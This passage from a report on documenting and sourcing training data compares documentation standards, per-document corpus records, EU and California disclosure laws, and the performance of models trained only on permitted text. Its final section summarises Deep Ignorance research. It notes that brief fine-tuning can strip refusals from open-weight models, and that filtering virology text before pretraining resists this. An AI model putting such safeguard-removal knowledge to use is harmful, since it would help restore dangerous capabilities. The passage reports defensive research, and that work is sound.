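*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adapts an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its test results and recommended uses. It lists questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. In its answers, the Frisian archive would copy the exact wording of its consent form, explain how speakers can revoke consent, and state whether it kept the original audio, but there is no question about dialect.

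The main aim of a datasheet is to make the people who build a dataset think about what they are doing. Gebru and colleagues therefore oppose filling it in automatically, and they worded the questions to discourage yes or no answers. They do not intend datasheets to track provenance or to prove what a dataset contains, though both uses matter for a national corpus. An early draft grouped the questions on law and ethics in a separate section. Product teams at two large technology companies tended to avoid that section, so the final version spreads its questions over the others.

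*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) sets out a documentation format designed for language data. The second version, explained in *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021), has 15 parts and is the best place to record the farmer's dialect. The archive would give the language tag *fy-NL*, which covers all West Frisian in the Netherlands, and add a description such as "Wood Frisian as spoken by bilingual people over 70 around Drachten". It would report the ages, genders and first languages of both speakers and transcribers, because a volunteer from another part of Friesland may hear or spell the farmer's words differently. It would also list the processing steps in order.

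Two pieces of advice in the guide make data statements less useful for tracing one interview. To protect privacy, Bender and colleagues tell builders to report speakers' backgrounds for the whole dataset. They also tell builders to link only to the immediate source, so the statement for the Dutch translations would point to the Frisian transcripts, and a reader would need the transcripts' own statement to reach the recordings. The guide mentions consent only in the section on ethical review and has no separate section on withdrawal.

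The UW Tech Policy Lab published a third version, *Data Statements Guide III*, in 2024. Bender announced it as an aid for both planning and documenting data collection. It builds on McMillan-Major's research with Deaf and Indigenous communities.

Google developed its data cards over two years with 12 of its teams. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) identifies 31 themes that a card should cover, from funding to known biases, and breaks each theme into questions at three levels of detail. A card for the Frisian interviews might first state that the dataset includes age and language, then whether the archive collected these deliberately, and finally why it did so and how that might affect later uses.

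Consent is not one of the 31 themes, but Pushkarna and colleagues mention it as a topic that can affect a dataset at every stage, and they offer a grid for tracking such topics from planning to use. To fill in the grid, the archive would have to record what the farmer signed, whether her consent covers translation, and whether later users have stayed within that consent. Asking whether it covers translation would probably have exposed the conflict with the CC BY licence.

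Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. MLCommons, a consortium of AI companies and universities, released it in 2024, building on schema.org, the vocabulary that search engines use to interpret web pages. A Croissant file gives a dataset's name, licence and language, lists its files, and describes the columns in its tables so that software can load the data automatically. An extension for responsible AI adds properties for how people collected and annotated the data, what personal information it contains and who will maintain it.

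Most of those extra properties hold free text. A program could read from the archive's file that the licence is CC BY and the language is Frisian, but the limit on consent would be a sentence that software can't reliably act on. To get round this, the archive could record what each speaker allowed as a code in a new column of its interview table, and declare that column in the Croissant file so that any program could filter on it. In the first version of Croissant, the archive would have to invent the codes.

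The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM and Walmart, published its provenance standards in 2024 for firms that obtain data from one another. The standards have 22 fields, grouped under source, provenance and use, but none for dialect. They include the issuer, the place of origin, the method used to generate the data, the licence and the location of the consent documents. Another field links to the records of any datasets the current one derives from, so a buyer could work back from the Dutch translations to the transcripts and recordings.

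| Information about the interview | Datasheet | Data statement | Data card | Croissant with extension | Data and Trust Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Yes | Link | Under legal policies | Yes, readable by programs | Yes |
| Scope of consent | Exact wording | Under ethical review | No theme | Free text | Link to the document |
| Withdrawal | How speakers can revoke consent | No place | Deletion and retention policies | Free text | No place |
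| Language variety | No question | Tag and description | No theme | Tag only | No place |
| Speaker background | Groups and their shares | Detailed, for the whole dataset | Under representation | Free text | No place |
| Processing history | Description; whether raw data survives | Ordered steps | Description | Mostly free text | Method; link to source records |

A project that wrote both a datasheet and a data statement would cover every row. It might still be unable to carry out a withdrawal, because none of the five standards requires a number that links the farmer to her recording, its transcript and every copy of the translation.

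### Records attached to each document

Common Corpus, an open dataset from Pleias, has a record for each of its 517 million documents. Each record contains an identifier, one of six broad types, the collection, licence, date, title, creator, language, word and token counts, and the text (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, *Common Corpus*, 2025).

If the farmer's interview reached Common Corpus in Dutch translation, its record might give the archive's identifier, CC BY as the license, 2026 as the date, "Interview 147" as the title, the archive as the creator and Dutch as the language. These entries would be accurate, but the farmer would not appear as creator even under a pseudonym, because that field holds the institution that published or collected a text. The record would also omit the Frisian original, the translation program and the limit on her consent. The identifier often links to the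 original page, which might still have this information.

Even simple fields are harder to use than they look. The licence field contains "CC-By" for 288 billion tokens and "CC-BY-4.0" for another 2 billion, so an exact search for one label will miss the other. Another 10 billion tokens are labelled "Open license", which doesn't identify a licence. A program assigns the language, and its list includes both Spanish and Castilian, which are the same language. The program also labels 36 billion tokens as Latin, more than it labels as Italian or Polish, although Langlais and colleagues describe Latin as a small part of their cultural collection. Some of those tokens may come from badly scanned books in other languages.

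The records in Common Corpus have no field for processing, which matters more here than in most corpora. Pleias uses a language model to correct scanning errors, and on badly damaged pages this model may in effect write new text. The company also replaces personal details with invented but realistic ones. Its tool at first recognised only 55 to 60% of the texts that contained phone numbers, and extra rules raised this to 85%. Someone who finds a phone number in the corpus therefore can't tell from the record whether it is invented or a real one that the tool missed. A yes or no field for each step would have settled this and taken little space. The average document has about 2,100 words, so even a 500-character record for each would add only around 4% to the size of the corpus.

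An independent researcher in Warsaw, without outside funding, has built a far more detailed set of records. The corpus, Wieszcz-XIX, contains 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. Kocur (2026) describes a table with a row for each of its 294,369 documents, giving the digitising institution, year, place, type, language and the basis for believing that the text is free to use. Most documents come from the Internet Archive, an American digital library. For 93.0% of these, the holding library has stated that the work is in the public domain. Another 2,961 have only a weaker statement, and 17,386 have none.

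Kocur still publishes documents that lack a rights statement, but flags them. A cautious developer can easily drop them, while one in a country with looser rules can keep them. Common Corpus has a licence label but doesn't record who vouches for it, so its users have to accept or reject Pleias's judgement as a whole.

| Information | Common Corpus, each document | Wieszcz-XIX, each document |
|---|---|---|
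| Right to use | Licence label | Basis of the claim; licence for works from Wolne Lektury, a Polish online library |
| Consent | None | None |
| Removal | No field | No field; contact for claims and a published list of exclusions |
| Language | Detected by a program | Language, with year and place of publication |
| People | Institution that published or collected the text | Digitising institution; author and translator for Wolne Lektury works |
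| Processing | None | Estimated rate of scanning errors; digital fingerprint of the collected file |

Wieszcz-XIX also has a ledger of the documents its filters rejected, with the filter settings used at the time. If Kocur loosens a filter, the program rechecks the documents that the stricter version rejected. A national project could use the same method to recover dialect. If a language filter discards the farmer's Frisian as bad Dutch, the ledger records the decision, and a later team with a better filter can reverse it.

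This level of detail was practical because libraries had already catalogued the material. Kocur's documents also raise few consent questions, since the people who wrote them are long dead. A corpus that includes living speakers would need fields for consent and withdrawal, which neither of these corpora has.

### What the law makes developers publish

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025, and the requirement took effect for new models that August. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

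The template has three parts. In the first, the developer identifies the model and gives the rough size of its training data. Text has only three size bands, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the Dutch public corpus and one nearly twenty times larger would fall in the same band. The second part covers sources: public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, web crawls, user data and synthetic data. The third covers measures to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content.

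Developers have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data they used for that type of content, and they can describe the rest in general terms. For web crawls, they list the top 10% of domains by the amount of text taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For licensed data, developers state that they have agreements and which types of content these cover, without naming the other party.

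A few hundred Frisian interviews would fall far below the threshold for public datasets, so the farmer could read the summary of every model on the European market and still not know which of them had trained on her words. A newspaper with a large website is more likely to find its domain listed. The Dutch national project already does more than the template requires, because it voluntarily publishes descriptions of its collections, including its licensed text.

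California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026 to generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers 12 points, including the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number and types of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed it, how the developer cleaned it, and when it was collected. The law does not require developers to list domains. It sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably have to go through California's general law on unfair business practices.

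Developers who were already open had little trouble with these rules. The Swiss team published a completed EU summary alongside Apertus, and the American-French company Hugging Face did the same for its small model SmolLM3. In California, OpenAI and Anthropic posted short pages that name broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed data, user data and synthetic data. An author cannot tell from these pages whether a particular book or site is included. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the California law at the end of December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. A federal judge declined to suspend the law in March 2026.

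Some vagueness in the disclosures is reasonable, because both laws are meant to give an overview and a competitor could use a full list of sources to copy a developer's training mix. But neither law requires developers to report whether the people in the data agreed to its use. China's rules have a different purpose, since they require developers to screen sources for prohibited content.

### Who fills in the forms, and who reads them

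In 2024, Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou analysed 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI datasets and models. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, but popular datasets also tend to come from larger teams with time to write it. Even in the popular group, the section on what to consider before using the data made up only 2.1% of the text. The cards mostly described what the dataset contained and how to load it.

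A separate study by Liang, Zou and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect, though for models instead of datasets. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads rose moderately afterwards. This suggests that some people read the cards, or that the site shows well-documented models to more people, but it doesn't show that anyone made better choices.

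The best evidence on how readers react to dataset documentation is a small experiment from 2021. Karen Boyd gave machine-learning engineers a dataset with ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while they worked. Some also received a datasheet, which helped them notice and understand the problems. The experiment had only 23 participants, each with one dataset to consider, so its findings may not apply to a team assembling a pretraining corpus from fifty collections.

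Pushkarna and colleagues found several problems with how teams at Google filled in data cards. To save time, teams liked to start from a finished card for a similar dataset, and they copied answers that were false for their own. They also deleted questions that seemed irrelevant, which made cards hard to compare, and wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. Bender and colleagues' guide tells builders to state plainly what they don't know, but "N/A" can mean that a question doesn't apply, that nobody checked, or that the answer is embarrassing. When Pushkarna's team asked 30 experienced colleagues for examples of excellent documentation, none could offer one, though they quickly came up with bad ones.

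Filling in a card did help in one of the case studies. A team had labelled the apparent age of people in 30,000 photographs, and its card disclosed that nearly 40% of the labels were "unknown". Reviewers asked whether that was acceptable, which led to a discussion of when annotators should use the label. The card was useful because someone outside the team had to read it before approving the dataset.

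People also pay attention to a form when a later step depends on it. Van Oort and colleagues record a risk level for each collection in the Dutch corpus, based on factors such as offensive language and personal information. This level helps determine how often each collection is repeated in training, and riskier collections are generally repeated less. An engineer setting those proportions has to look at the record, and a wrong entry could cause a collection to be repeated too often or too rarely.

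Publishing a documentation standard is easier than getting researchers to use it. *Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) treats adoption of its format as a separate task alongside improving it. Requiring a format seems to get it adopted faster. Since 2025, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has required a Croissant file for papers that present datasets, and ministries that fund national corpora could set a similar condition.

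### Paperwork or evidence

Given this record, a sceptic can fairly dismiss documentation as paperwork. Builders write it late, copy it from one another and leave out the awkward parts, and hardly anyone checks it. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that documentation takes time and can expose an organisation to legal risk, which gives lawyers a reason to keep it vague. Machine-readable documentation also spreads errors faster. If an uploader picks the wrong licence from a menu, as Longpre and colleagues found to be common, an automatically generated Croissant file will repeat the mistake.

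People can check records for individual items against other information, which they can rarely do with a description of a whole corpus. For Wieszcz-XIX, Kocur compared the year in the catalogue with the year in the document's identifier, where there was one, and they agreed for 98.6% of 166,648 documents. He also searched for creators who died in 1956 or later, whose works may still be in copyright. The search found 915 documents, of which 849 were periodical issues with an editor listed as creator. That leaves 66 of nearly 300,000 documents for a person to examine.

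These checks also found errors. Kocur had filtered the works from Wolne Lektury by literary period, which describes the original work but not its translation. After training his models, he read the library's record for each document and found 79 translations still in copyright and 11 volumes of Proust translated in the late 1930s. The original card would have described the corpus as Polish up to 1918, and a reader would have needed more than that card, such as the table of translators, to spot the mistake.

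Software can take over some of this work. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes a scheme in which a language model reads a paper about a dataset and answers set questions, such as whether the dataset is for pretraining. The model must explain each answer and cite the part of the paper that supports it, so a person can look up the passage. This catches missing and unsupported answers, but not false statements in the paper itself. Language models can also differ widely in their judgments. When Kocur had five of them apply one written definition of prejudice to the same 301 passages, the share they marked as prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%. Judging prejudice is harder than checking whether a licence is present, but the disagreement is a good reason to use models to find entries that people should check.

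Gebru and colleagues' argument against automating documentation still holds for the questions that need thought. A program can record the date of the farmer's interview and the version of the translation software, but only the archive's staff can explain why they interviewed mostly people over 70, or decide whether consent to speech research covers training a chatbot. A sensible project would automate the first kind of record and spend its staff time on the second.

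To keep the farmer's neighbours from recognising her, the archive could publish only a random number, a broad variety label and a consent code for each interview, and restrict access to the rest.

Consent is the hardest entry to verify from outside, because a code in a column shows only that someone entered it. An auditor with access to the archive can test it by picking interviews at random and asking to see the signed forms. If 5% of the forms were missing, a sample of 60 would include at least one missing form about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). The check takes an afternoon, but it requires each interview to have its own number linked to its form.

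## What does using only permitted data cost in performance?

A project that knows the terms on which it obtained each document can leave out whatever it has no right to use. Leaving text out usually weakens a model, by an amount that depends on the rule. The Swiss rule honours opt-outs and removes a small share of the web, while the Dutch rule requires permission and removes nearly all of it. Evidence that the Swiss rule reduces performance only slightly therefore doesn't show that the Dutch rule would do the same.

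### The cost of honouring opt-outs

Fan and colleagues call the loss from honouring refusals the data compliance gap. They compare two otherwise identical models, one trained on a full web collection and the other on the same collection without the pages whose owners have opted out. The gap is the full model's score minus the filtered model's score, so a positive gap means that honouring refusals made the model worse. The gap varies with the test, the size of the model and the amount of training text.

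The exact way to measure the performance gap is to train two models from scratch, one on text filtered for permission and one on unfiltered text. It takes less compute to train one model on filtered text and then continue its training in two short, separate runs, one on filtered text alone and one with some of the removed pages mixed back in. This second method also simulates a developer who starts with free text and buys licences later.

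Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Across ten standard tests of knowledge and common sense, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5 and the one trained on the filtered corpus averaged 42.8. To simulate the whole news industry opting out, they also trained a model without the sites of 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4% of the tokens. That model averaged 42.6.

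These averages offer limited reassurance, because models this small fail many of the tests anyway. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers to each question, both models got about 20% right, the same as guessing. The filtered model's lead depends on Winogrande, a test with two possible answers, where it scored 57.5 and the full model 52.2. Without that test, the filtered model falls slightly behind, by 41.1 to 41.4. Differences of this size are probably noise. The experiment rules out a large loss at this scale, but not a moderate one.

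In more specialised tests, though, the filtered model was worse at facts that appear in tables, lists or databases, and at resisting false statements written to mislead AI models. Fan and colleagues suspect that the first loss comes from the missing science and medical sites, which publish many tables, and the second from the missing newspapers. Performance did not fall on questions about recent events and politics, where one would expect newspapers to matter most, even after the team had removed all 1,158 publishers.

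Refused data helped most clearly in medicine. The team took a model trained on 1.6 trillion filtered tokens and trained it on another 100 billion. When the extra text included refused medical sites, the score on biomedical research questions rose from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on health and science claims rose from 44.5 to 46.9. Refused news sites and refused maths and science sites made no consistent difference. But among the 50 sites that lost the most pages, the medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and the news sites about 1 billion, so medicine may stand out partly because it had more text. Those 10 billion tokens came from nine sites, few enough for a ministry to negotiate with each one.

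The effect of opt-outs on a large model is much harder to estimate, because a large model can memorise more and so has more knowledge to lose. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from New York Times articles, with four options each. The full model got 28.9% right and the filtered model 27.5%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, a far larger model from 2024, got 89.8% right without being shown the articles during the test. It might have learned those facts from the newspaper's own pages, from copies or from other reporting, and we can't tell which from experiments on small models.

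### What publishers' text adds in Norwegian

In late 2023, Norwegian rights holders told their government that they wanted compensation if developers trained models on their work. The culture ministry asked the National Library to find out how much that work contributed to a model's performance. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting Mímir project, which trained 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters, using 270,000 hours of computing on AI chips.

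The team built a base corpus of 40 billion words and an extended corpus of 82 billion. The base corpus is mostly web text, with Wikipedia, government reports, computer code and old books and newspapers. The extended corpus adds 27 billion words of books and newspapers that publishers control. The team also added 15 billion words, mainly foreign web pages, code and Wikipedia, to keep the balance between languages the same. Comparing the two corpora therefore measures the effect of more text as well as the effect of protected text.

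Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the base model went through its corpus about three times and the extended model about twice. The team then continued training the base model for 10,000 more steps on one kind of publishers' text at a time. It tested all the models on 28 Norwegian tasks, grouped into nine skills, each scored out of 100.

| Skill | Base | Extended | Base, then newspapers | Base, then fiction |
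|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising positive and negative reviews | 69.5 | 77.1 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 39.7 |
| Common sense | 39.9 | 41.3 | 37.8 | 41.4 |
| Norwegian grammar and idiom | 38.3 | 47.6 | 58.2 | 41.2 |
| Summarising | 32.5 | 41.0 | 29.3 | 28.4 |
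| Translation | 41.6 | 40.2 | 52.9 | 37.3 |
| Variety and readability | 59.7 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| Total | 414.0 | 441.8 | 440.4 | 408.2 |

The extended model's total score is 6.7% higher than the base model's. Newspapers alone raised the total by 6.4% and nonfiction books by about 3%, but fiction lowered it by 1.4%. De la Rosa and colleagues describe fiction as the only kind of text that hurt performance, but in their detailed scores, translated books also lowered the total by 1.1%. Many of the translated books are probably novels.

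Most of the tests suit newspapers better than novels. The model trained with fiction produced the most varied language in the experiment, but none of the 28 tasks involves writing a story. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest new tests for creative writing and for understanding plots. Until such tests exist, a compensation scheme based on these scores would pay novelists nothing, or even charge them.

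The experiment lacks a control in which the base model gets 10,000 further steps on its own text, so some of the gain from newspapers may come from the additional training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fiction model had the same additional training and got worse.

The gains are also concentrated in a few skills. Reviews, grammar and idiom, and summarising account for over nine-tenths of the extended model's lead. World knowledge rose by only 2.3 points, and newspapers alone raised it by less than half a point. On these tests, publishers' text mostly improved the models' Norwegian and added little factual knowledge.

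### Starting from a foreign model

The team repeated the main comparison with an existing model instead of models trained from scratch. It took Mistral 7B, a French company's open model trained mostly on English, and continued its training on each Norwegian corpus.

| Starting point | Base corpus | Extended corpus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 414.0 | 441.8 | 6.7% |
| From scratch, then instruction tuning | 445.4 | 458.4 | 2.9% |
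| From Mistral | 480.3 | 483.0 | 0.6% |
| From Mistral, then instruction tuning | 503.4 | 503.9 | 0.1% |

Starting from Mistral raised the base model's total by 66 points, more than twice what the extended corpus added. Mistral scored 448.0 without further training, higher than any model trained from scratch scored before instruction tuning. After tuning, the only one of those models to score higher was the one trained on the extended corpus. Mistral also had the highest score on world knowledge, at 58.9.

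De la Rosa and colleagues see two possible reasons why publishers' text then added so little. The amount of training may matter more than the kind of text, with a model already trained on a great deal of text gaining less from more. Mistral may also have already trained its model on similar material, but nobody outside the company can check because it doesn't disclose its training data in enough detail. The team counts this among the flaws of its own design and wishes it had used a model with published training data, such as the American OLMo. It therefore remains unclear how much Norwegian publishers' books can improve a model.

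### Why the English and Norwegian results may differ

Removing protected text made little difference in English but a clear difference in Norwegian. A plausible explanation is that when one English publisher is removed, other sites still republish or report the same facts, as Fan and colleagues found with New York Times articles. Norwegian has fewer sites, so a local paper's report on a fishing dispute may exist nowhere else online. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

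The Norwegian scores only weakly support the idea that lost facts are the main problem. If they were, publishers' text should have improved world knowledge most, but it improved grammar and idiom far more. The main shortage in Norwegian may be of carefully edited prose, whatever its subject.

A simpler explanation is that the two teams removed very different amounts. Fan and colleagues removed 8% of their tokens, or about 12% when news publishers are included. The Norwegian base corpus leaves out the third of the extended corpus that publishers control, along with the other additions. Events after Mímir fit this explanation. When the team reported its results, some rights holders asked it to reinterpret the agreements covering their text, and it could no longer release the base models. In the closest Norwegian equivalent of an opt-out, the team removed about a billion words of newspaper text,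 roughly 2.5% of the base corpus, and trained new models that performed as well as the old ones.

To separate these explanations, someone would have to remove the same share of text in both languages and test the models on facts that only local publishers report. Until then, a small country can reasonably expect little harm from a few refusals, but it shouldn't assume it can do without its publishers altogether.

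### GPT-NL's scores

Mímir's base corpus is still mostly web text, so it can't be used to measure how much the Dutch rule reduces performance. GPT-NL does follow that rule, and TNO has published its scores in *System Architecture Document*, a December 2025 technical report (de Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025). GPT-NL has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens between June and December 2025.

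The team tested it with EuroEval, a public set of language tests. The scores below are for the pretrained model, before instruction tuning. On the grammar, knowledge and common sense tests, guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100.

| Skill | English | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising positive and negative opinions | 58 | 90 |
| Finding names in a text | 38 | 36 |
| Judging grammar | 17 | 19 |
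| Reading comprehension | 66 | 51 |
| Knowledge | 10 | 2 |
| Common sense | 3 | −2 |
| Summarising | 67 | 61 |

These numbers drew little attention until June 2026, when Edwin Rijgersberg, who had led the Forensic Institute's part of the project until September 2025, analysed them on his blog. He compared four of the Dutch scores with those of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral Small 3.2. At least two of these models beat GPT-NL on each test, though none of the three had a particular focus on Dutch. In the Open Future analysis, Keller then added the smaller Apertus model, which has 8 billion parameters and beat GPT-NL on all four tests. On Dutch knowledge it scored 41.5, about the same as GPT-3.5, against GPT-NL's 2. Keller also explains that a model that can't summarise Dutch well still scores about 61 on the summarising test.

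Keller concludes that GPT-NL's sourcing policy is holding it back, but concedes that he can't prove it. GPT-NL and Apertus differ in much more than their sourcing rules. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, about eight times as many as GPT-NL, from a different mix of languages and sources. TNO trained GPT-NL on 88 chips for about six months. With the same chips and time, it could not have processed many more tokens even if it had used the whole web, so some of the gap is due to its small budget. A fair test would compare GPT-NL with a model of the same size trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of web text.

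The sourcing policy did cause one measurable problem, the repetition of Dutch text. GPT-NL had 61 billion tokens of Dutch out of 549 billion. The team wanted Dutch to make up a quarter of the training mix but began with only about 21 billion Dutch tokens, so it showed the model each Dutch text nearly seven times in the first of three rounds. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model learns almost as much from the first four or so repetitions as from new text, and steadily less after that. HPLT's 150 billion Dutch tokens, which the rules excluded, would have made most of this repetition unnecessary.

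Too little Dutch can't be the only cause, because the model does badly in English too. It had about 208 billion tokens of English and still scored 3 on common sense. On ARC-Easy, a set of English school science questions, it got about 60% right during training, while Fan and colleagues' models got 69 to 70% with a seventeenth of the parameters and a nineteenth of the training. The two teams may have run the test differently, but their training text also differed. The small models learned from web pages that a classifier had picked for their educational value, while much of GPT-NL's English came from old scanned books. The kind of English text a project uses may matter as much as the amount.

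De Oliveira Filho and colleagues also note that some tests require the model to answer with a single letter, a format GPT-NL struggles with. This may make its knowledge look worse than it is. But Apertus took the same tests, also without instruction tuning, so the format doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

GPT-NL is also weak at finding and combining information in long texts, a skill that has little to do with factual knowledge. In tests that hide the information in a text, a version from before the last round of training averaged 80% with texts of about 4,000 tokens and 70% with texts of about 16,000, while Llama 3.1 averaged 95% and 92%. This matters because GPT-NL's main planned uses include answering questions from documents. It also suggests that the model's weaknesses are not all due to missing web text.

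### TNO's view of its model

Keller calls GPT-NL's scores provisional because instruction tuning often improves a model's scores somewhat. The technical report gives early results for instruction tuning, from the version before the last round. The team tuned GPT-NL and Olmo 2 on the same instructions. Olmo 2 is an open American model with 32 billion parameters and about six times as much pretraining. It was only marginally better on TNO's own tests of summarising, simplifying and answering from documents, but those test questions came from the same sources as the instructions. On EuroEval, the tuned versions of GPT-NL still did poorly on many tasks, especially reasoning and knowledge.

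TNO's public statements have been more positive. Computer Weekly quotes its February 2026 progress report as saying that GPT-NL already beats older models such as GPT-3 at summarising. In TNO's *GPT-NL Progress Report #2* (2026), the team says it corrects for tests that don't suit Dutch well. This is reasonable, since two of the Dutch tests on which GPT-NL did worst are machine translations of English ones. IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026), an account of an April talk by TNO's Saskia Lensink, argues for a model that is "good enough". GPT-NL may be good enough to summarise a council report on a municipality's own computers, but with a knowledge score of 2, it should not be used to answer questions without a source document.

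### Models trained only on openly licensed text

English-language models offer better evidence of how using only permitted data affects performance than the comparison of GPT-NL with Apertus, because their size and training were more closely matched. In June 2025, Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester, Colin Raffel and colleagues released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is out of copyright or under open licences. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. These did about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on similar numbers of tokens that included ordinary web pages.

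The Comma models did relatively well on school and university knowledge and worse on everyday common sense, such as knowing which household object to use for a task. People mostly write about such things on hobby sites, forums and advice pages, few of which have an open licence.

Pleias, the company behind Common Corpus, has trained its own models on openly licensed text. They are small, with at most 3 billion parameters in the first series, and the company has focused on answering questions from documents the user supplies, where a model needs less knowledge of its own. GPT-NL is another test of this material, since most of its public text came from Common Corpus. Its English results are much less encouraging than Comma's.

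One likely reason is that the projects define permission differently. The Common Pile accepts ShareAlike licences, so its models were trained on Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which contain many of the kinds of facts that knowledge tests cover. GPT-NL excludes both. If the legal analysis that Keller cites is right, the Dutch team could have used this material and still kept its promise to use only text with permission. Requiring permission would then cause a modest performance loss in English, and refusing ShareAlike text would cause a considerable further loss. Nobody has trained GPT-NL both with and without Wikipedia, so the size of that further loss is a guess.

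Relying on permission also reduces performance more as models get larger. About two trillion tokens of English are available under open or nearly open licences, which is enough to train a model like Llama 2. A developer who wanted 15 trillion would have to repeat the data many times or turn to the web. Developers working in Dutch or Norwegian would reach the limit much sooner. Honouring opt-outs doesn't create the same shortage, since more than nine-tenths of the web text remains.

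### Training a model or supplying the text

All these comparisons are between weak models. GPT-NL's founders aimed for roughly the level of GPT-3.5, a 2022 model several generations behind the best models of late 2026. The strongest model in the Norwegian experiment has 7 billion parameters and is far weaker than any current commercial assistant. The few points gained or lost by using only permitted data are small compared with that gap, and no national corpus would close it on a budget of €13.5 million, however permissive its rules.

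A state that mainly wants good service in its own language would therefore do better to take a strong open model and train it further. In Norway, this brought a larger gain than all the publishers' books and newspapers combined, and leaving those texts out then made almost no difference. The country depends on training text it can't inspect, but unlike a customer of a commercial service, it keeps a copy of the model. Keller describes how the sudden loss of access to Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 set off a debate in the Netherlands about dependence on American companies.

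A country that supplies text to foreign developers, as Estonia offered to do, could in principle get its language into much better models, but there is little evidence of how much this would achieve. Norwegian publishers' text raised the Mistral-based model's total score by 0.6%, which suggests that a model already trained on a lot of text gains little on general tests. But a much larger model can store more rare facts, and those tests include few questions whose answers appear only in local newspapers. A ministry would probably contribute most by offering what crawlers can't reach, such as scanned books, newspaper archives and recorded speech, since the developer is likely to have web pages in its language already.

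A country can also measure the value of its text for training before it signs any licensing deals. Norway's Mímir project used 270,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $540,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. That is a small fraction of the Dutch project's budget, and the results gave Norway figures to use in negotiations with authors and companies. Developers abroad are unlikely to run such an experiment for a language with five million speakers, and would have little reason to publish the results if they did.

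Performance is the weakest reason to train a model from scratch, but doing so makes sense for a state that needs to know everything its model was trained on, or that wants a fully documented starting point for experiments like Norway's. Such a state can honour opt-outs with little measured loss in performance, except in medicine and a few other specialised subjects, where it may want to buy licences. If it requires explicit permission for every text, it should include Wikipedia where its lawyers allow, choose its English texts as carefully as those in its national language, and expect a model that works best when given the relevant document.

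## Does knowing the source of training text make a model behave better?

If good records of where training text came from also made a model more truthful or less harmful, that would make up for part of the performance lost by using only permitted data. But the records can affect the model only if a developer acts on them.

A developer who knows where training text came from can drop certain sources, label each text with its source during training, or repeat some sources more often than others. Experiments show that dropping text can greatly change what a model knows and how it answers, but the researchers chose that text by subject rather than by source. Source labels make training more efficient and give developers some control over a model's tone. The Dutch project repeats its riskier collections less often, but the effect is unknown.

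### Dropping text about dangerous biology

A model that has learned a lot of virology can help someone misuse that knowledge. Developers usually address this after pretraining by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. But if the model's parameters are public, anyone can continue its training, and a few hundred steps (small updates to the parameters) are often enough to undo the refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed virology text from the training data before pretraining.

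The team had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology, then searched a web collection of 500 billion tokens for those terms. They kept the roughly 92% of web documents that contained fewer than two of the terms. The strictest filter removed all the others, while a gentler version had a classifier review some of them and restore those it judged harmless.

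The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, did about as well on general knowledge as an unfiltered one. On questions about sensitive biology, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They also resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of biology text meant to teach them the missing knowledge. That is more than ten times as much training as models protected by the best existing methods resisted. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it, so a filtered model with a search engine is less safe than these results suggest.

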